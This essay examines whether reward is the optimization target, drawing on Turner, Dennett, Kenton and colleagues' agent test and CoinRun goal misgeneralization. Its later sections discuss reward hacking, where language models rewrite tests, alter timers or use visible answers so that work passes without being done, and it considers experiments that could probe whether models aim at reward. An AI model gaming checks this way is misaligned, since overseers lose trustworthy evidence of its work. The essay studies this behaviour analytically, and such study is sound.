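In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption that a model trained on reward will want reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argued that ordinary reinforcement learning would not generally produce such a system.

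Turner argues that an update strengthens the processes that led to a reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led it to do so, such as recognising and grasping rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button strengthens its habits, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes us think of something the robot enjoys.

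Turner also considered the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. He answered, using the same example from evolution, that a process that selects for something need not produce a thing that pursues it. He added that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with it. If the goal of a maze is the only red object, training favours going to red objects as much as it favours reaching the goal. Sober would want to qualify this, because redness did not earn the points. But Turner is right about the habit, because approaching red things brought the agent to the goal and so caused its success.

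In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with him, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Some programs support gwern's view. A chess program that looks ahead and picks the line with the best predicted result chooses its moves using what earned it points in training. Such a program can have winning as its goal in a way that the CoinRun agent did not have the coin as its goal.

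Language models are harder to classify. They are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. In 2022 Turner said he had not yet analysed this case. He now thinks it more likely that models will seek reward, partly because of this earlier training, but he denies that the cheating observed in 2025 shows that they do. Cheating on a test is an unintended way of doing a task, and models may do it without caring about the number the training program records.

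Part of this dispute comes from using "goal" for two things. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay from December 2025, separates a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which feedback uses to change the agent. A person learning to throw darts aims at the board, while a coach's marks change how she throws, even if she never thinks about them. People keep learning while they act, so the aiming and the feedback happen together, which may be why we confuse the two notions. Once a model's training has ended, only the aiming continues. Reward is the success metric of training, and whether it is also the trained model's target state depends on the model.

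### A test for agents, applied to training

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build an experimental test from Dennett's idea that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons". They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, since its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

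Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with a probability of 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that can learn about the change over repeated trials will start to go left. A mouse that keeps choosing right will get the cheese 30 per cent of the time.

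By this test the training process is an agent and the trained model usually is not. If developers change which actions earn points and train again, the process will produce different behaviour, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of levels. The finished CoinRun agent kept running right. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and they apply it to a thermostat too. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. They consider it an important insight that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them", which is close to what Dennett said about derived intentionality.

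The answer is less clear for trained models that can read. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to inform when the consequences of their actions change, because one can tell them. One can also tell a language model that a command now deletes files instead of copying them. If the model then stops using the command, it has adapted with its parameters frozen, and so passes the test in a way that the CoinRun agent does not.

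Natural selection also passes Kenton and colleagues' test. If birds stopped hunting by sight, eye spots would lose their advantage, and over many generations moths would evolve different wings. They do not discuss evolution in these terms, but this extension follows directly from what their test measures. Passing the test therefore cannot show that training has more of a goal than Mother Nature has.

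DiFrisco and Gawne's requirement that we be able to link a goal to something besides its results separates training from natural selection. The reward rule exists before training begins, and anybody can read it without waiting to see what the model does. Training can also fail to achieve a high reward, so "training aims at high reward" isn't trivially true. A training process therefore has about as good a claim to a goal as a thermostat has, largely because somebody set the target in both cases.

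Some training processes contain something like a belief. Many reinforcement learning methods train two parts together, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide the updates to the actor, and they can be wrong. Von Bülow concluded that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs could hardly ever be false and so added nothing to an explanation, but a critic's false estimate can explain why training made a bad move more likely.

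Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and the critic in their CoinRun agent. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through and continued right all 114 times it reached it. So even "the agent wanted to reach the wall" is true only of the critic.

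Kenton and colleagues model the actor and critic as two agents with different objectives, or as one agent in a coarser description of the system. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables we include. We therefore have to choose the variables before we can use their test to determine whether the goal in a training run belongs to the critic, to the whole learning algorithm or to an arrangement that includes the developers.

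### What goal talk predicts

In principle, the update rule is enough to predict everything that happens in training, as population genetics is enough for evolution. But nobody can work through billions of parameters by hand to see what a model will be like, so describing training in terms of goals has the kind of advantage Dennett claimed for the intentional stance.

The principle that training favours whatever scores well is useful for predicting problems before a run begins. A developer who asks how a model could score well without doing the task will look for visible test answers, editable files and timers that the model could alter, all of which models have exploited. She can do this without knowing how the network works or imagining that the training process has desires. The design stance is enough, as it is for finding ways to fool a coin detector.

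The slogan that training "wants" points predicts badly in detail. Training that "wanted" points would find every loophole, but the cheating rates in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* run from zero to nearly 14 per cent. The formula p(1 − p)(1 − s) gives one possible reason: models that rarely try to cheat at the start get little reinforcement for it, so two models with the same reward and the same loophole may end up behaving differently. The slogan also doesn't predict that a maze-runner will prefer yellow to diagonal, which depends on which features the network learns easily.

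Goal talk is more useful when we apply it to the trained model and find the goal by testing. Langosco and colleagues tested agents in a small grid of squares. For each path an agent took, they calculated how probable the path was if the agent was heading for some square, and how probable it was if the agent was following an arbitrary rule with no goal. They reported the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a smaller number means the path is more probable under that description.

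| Behaviour | Description as seeking a goal | Description as following an arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the right place in any arrangement | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes capably to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck when its starting point changes | 72 | 69 |

This method quantifies Dennett's idea of a real pattern. The goal description fits far better than the alternative for an agent that competently goes to the wrong place, and slightly worse for one that merely gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues warn that the method quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance which goals to consider. Where it works, it attributes to the agent a goal that does not appear in the training code.

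### A rationale is not yet a motive

Dennett's treatment of the broken-wing display suggests caution about a common explanation of reward hacking, that a model rewrites a test so its code will pass in order to get the reward. Cheating has a rationale if it became common because it earned points in training. That explains why the model has the habit, as deceiving predators explains why the bird has its display, but it leaves open whether anything in the model represents points or aims at them. Dennett did not apply his account to reward hacking, but he came close in an essay on neural networks. In a 1986 passage that Dennett (1989) quoted again in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, he wrote that systems that design themselves can settle on wise rules of thought without representing them, and that these rules need no more be represented than the principles of aerodynamics are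 in a bird's wing.

A language model may still represent more than the bird does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found signs that models recognise what the tests reward and that this recognition helps cause the cheating. This is evidence that the models represent some of the rationale themselves, so that part is no longer free-floating. But a model could recognise a loophole without wanting the points, just as a student may know exactly what an examiner will accept and use that knowledge to please her parents.

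Reading a motive from a network's internal activity is also difficult, for a reason Dennett described in the same essay. Researchers may find a unit that is always on when the subject is dogs, and call it the dog symbol. If they disable it, the network still tells dogs from cats almost as well as before. If they keep it and disable the units that seemed meaningless, the network stops working. So a signal that reliably accompanies cheating may not cause it, and researchers need to interfere with the signal, as those in the 2026 paper did, before concluding that it does.

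As in the pebble test for the cuckoo chick, researchers can learn more by changing what cheating achieves and seeing whether the model still cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* asks for reports on whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. Turner's definition suggests another test, in which the model must choose between a higher score with the task undone and a finished task with no score. A model that kept rewriting tests after learning that nobody would run them would be like the birds that still trail a wing on an island without predators.
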